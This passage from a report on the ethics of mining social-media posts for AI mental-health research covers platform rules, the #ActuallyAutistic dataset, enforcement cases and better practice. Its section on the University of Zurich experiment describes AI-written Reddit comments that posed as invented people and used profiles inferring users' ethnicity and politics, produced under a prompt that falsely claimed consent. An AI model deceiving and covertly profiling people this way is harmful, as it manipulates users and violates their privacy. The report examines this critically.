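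The checklist calls for authors to discuss consent but does not require them to obtain it. It also covers privacy norms, offensive content, storage and ethics-board approval. It has no question about telling people their posts are being used, screening for minors, the legal basis or outside AI services. One question covers how authors will make new datasets easy to find and reuse, which can conflict with protecting the people in them. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs many of the main conferences on language models, uses a similar checklist. Organisers could close several of the gaps in the tables by adding a question on each of the four missing topics.

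Researchers could also argue that telling people is impracticable. That argument is more convincing for the *MindSET* team, with about 220,000 users, than for Aquilina and colleagues, who used 1,198 posts. But either team could have published a notice and asked the forums' moderators to link to it, which takes little work even for a very large dataset.

Li and colleagues asked their model to identify the values behind each post, and the list of values included privacy and informed consent. They found that users who complained about chatbots often raised ethical concerns about consent and the use of their data. This gave them a particular reason to consider whether the same users would have wanted researchers to collect their posts, but they do not discuss this in the main text.

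### What X and Reddit allow

Platforms set their own limits, which can be stricter than the law. In 2025, X's developer rules barred anyone using its API from inferring sensitive characteristics of its users or storing such inferences. These characteristics included health, political beliefs, and sex life or sexual orientation. The rules allowed aggregate analysis if the analyst stored no personal data, such as usernames. This could permit a monthly chart of depression on X, but not a file of depression scores listed by username.

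Researchers cannot avoid these rules by scraping X instead, because its terms of service forbid scraping without written permission. A version that took effect in November 2024 set damages of $15,000 for every million posts accessed in a day beyond the first million. In June 2025, X also banned developers from using its posts to train large general-purpose models.

Reddit's Responsible Builder Policy, introduced in late 2025, requires developers and researchers to get approval before they use the API and bans everyone from using Reddit data to infer sensitive characteristics such as health or sexual orientation. Reddit's terms also forbid training AI models on posts without permission. Taken literally, the policy rules out using a system like UMer on new Reddit data, but Reddit reviews research projects separately and might allow one that the general rule forbids.

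Researchers' claims to follow the terms deserve checking. The *MindSET* team says its method complies fully with Reddit's privacy policies, citing the access Reddit gives outsiders through its official API. But the team collected its posts through Arctic Shift, an independent archive. Aquilina and colleagues also used a downloadable archive. Neither paper explains why Reddit's permission to use the API would extend to an archive.

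Following a platform's terms does not make a study ethical, as Proferes and colleagues point out. Individual forums have their own rules, often written to protect members, and a platform's general terms rarely address what the data are about or how someone plans to use them. Platforms also have commercial reasons for limiting access. Reddit sells posts to AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, so its decision to allow or refuse a university's use of Ana's posts would not show whether Ana agrees to it.

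### The #ActuallyAutistic study

Many autistic people use the hashtag #ActuallyAutistic because parents and professionals have so often spoken for them. Aditi Jaiswal and Peter Washington, of the University of Hawaii, collected about 6.5 million tweets from people who used the hashtag and from a comparison group. Using the hashtag as a label for autism, they trained models, which they later deleted, to tell the two groups apart. They hoped such models could eventually help diagnose autism, and they released the dataset so that others could use it.

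The people in the dataset had disclosed their autism openly, as Ana disclosed her depression, so the argument that posting publicly amounts to consent is about as strong here as it gets. It still did not satisfy many of them. They had used the hashtag to find one another and to argue about how others treat autistic people. The study turned their posts into training data for a tool that professionals might use to classify them, and nobody had asked whether they wanted one.

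The deletion followed criticism of the lack of consent, and the two researchers published a correction in 2024. In a commentary with three colleagues, they called for explicit consent and *participatory design*, in which community members help decide what researchers build and how. This goes further than most ethics boards would require. Deleting the data also prevents other scientists from checking the original results.

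Participatory design has limits. Autistic people disagree about whether software should try to detect autism, and a panel that approved a project could not consent for everyone who had used the hashtag. But a panel could have warned the researchers of likely objections before they collected millions of tweets.

### The University of Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where about 3.8 million members post their opinions and invite others to argue against them. The researchers wanted to measure how persuasive a language model could be. They told nobody in the forum until the experiment was over, although the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content. Some comments described invented experiences, including those of a male rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

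For one group of comments, the researchers had a model read the recipient's posting history and infer their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. A second model used this profile to write a personalised argument. The profiling instructions falsely stated that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and told the model not to worry about privacy.

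A university ethics committee reviewed the project in 2024. According to the university, the committee called it exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The forum's moderators said the researchers originally planned arguments based on people's values, then switched to arguments based on personal profiles without going back to the committee.

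The moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal action, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first argued that stopping publication would be disproportionate. The researchers then decided not to publish. The university said its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments.

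The team had argued that it needed to keep the experiment secret because people respond differently if they know they are talking to a machine. That may be true, but it does not justify inferring people's ethnicity and politics to profile them. The profiling made almost no difference to the draft results. Personalised comments changed people's minds about 18% of the time, compared with about 17% for comments written without a profile.

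Most of the public anger was about the deception. The US exemption for existing public data would not have covered a similar American study, because the researchers interacted with people. But if the team had profiled the same users without posting any comments, its work would have looked much like the studies in the tables. It would probably have caused no scandal, because the users would have had no way of finding out.

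### Enforcement against researchers

Regulators have occasionally penalised researchers over their use of social-media data. The case closest to AI health analysis concerned politics. In January 2022, Belgium's data-protection authority fined EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation, €2,700 and one of its researchers €1,200. In 2018 the organisation had studied tweets about a scandal involving an aide to the French president, Emmanuel Macron. When critics questioned its findings, it published spreadsheets covering more than 55,000 Twitter accounts, some of them classified by political leaning.

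The authority held that the GDPR still protects publicly visible personal data on social networks. It faulted the organisation for publishing the data without pseudonymising them and for not carrying out an impact assessment. A laboratory that published depression scores next to usernames would be doing something very similar, since health and political opinions are both special-category data. The fines were small, but the decision shows that regulators can penalise researchers even when they have good intentions and an academic purpose.

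American enforcement has depended more on broken promises. In 2019 the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan settled with the Federal Trade Commission over a personality quiz that supplied Cambridge Analytica with Facebook data. The commission said users were told the quiz would not collect their names or other identifying information, but it did. The settlement required Kogan to delete the data. Researchers who scrape a forum have usually made no such promise.

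Regulators do not seem to have penalised a university for inferring illness from public posts. This may partly be because such studies rarely cause traceable harm. Regulators also rely heavily on complaints, and people cannot complain about a study they do not know about.

### Better practice already in use

Some teams already work under stricter conditions than the law or their conference requires. Buyanov and colleagues analysed the contest's posts in a restricted-access environment and ran every large language model on their own machines. They write that this limited which models and experiments they could try. Their entry ranked near the bottom in some tasks and in the middle in others. They attribute this mainly to their methods, such as a classifier that failed to recognise irrelevant sentences, rather than to the restrictions. A small, older model with a simple prompt did surprisingly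 well on some measures of summary quality.

Other researchers control who receives their data. Ajmani and colleagues describe a team that shared its dataset only with people who gave a research or public-health reason for using it and agreed to keep it secure. The *MindSET* team also requires a signed agreement. Such agreements would protect people better if they stated whether recipients may send the posts to outside AI companies, since recipients can easily pass the data on by using a model's API.

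Dozens of teams use the same data in a contest, so the organisers could improve practice in every entry by publishing one notice, removing accounts that state an age under 18 and banning outside AI services. They could sometimes ask for consent too. For example, users filled in a questionnaire for eRisk's 2021 contest, which would have been a good time to explain how other teams would use their posts.

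Involving a community can also make the results more accurate. Aquilina and colleagues recruited raters who matched the forums they studied, such as veterans for a veterans' forum, and compared their judgements with those of outsiders and language models. When these raters found little or no distress in a post, the models that are free to download agreed with them only 31% to 44% of the time, and most of the models' errors were overestimates. A team relying only on such a model might have concluded that far more people were in distress than members of their own communities thought.

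This involvement was limited. Only 6% of the matched raters were active users of the forum whose posts they judged, and those who did not know it spent five to ten minutes browsing it first. The raters helped to interpret the posts but had no say in whether the researchers should collect them. Before the study began, moderators and regular members could have advised the researchers on whether to collect the posts and told them which ones members would not want outsiders to use.
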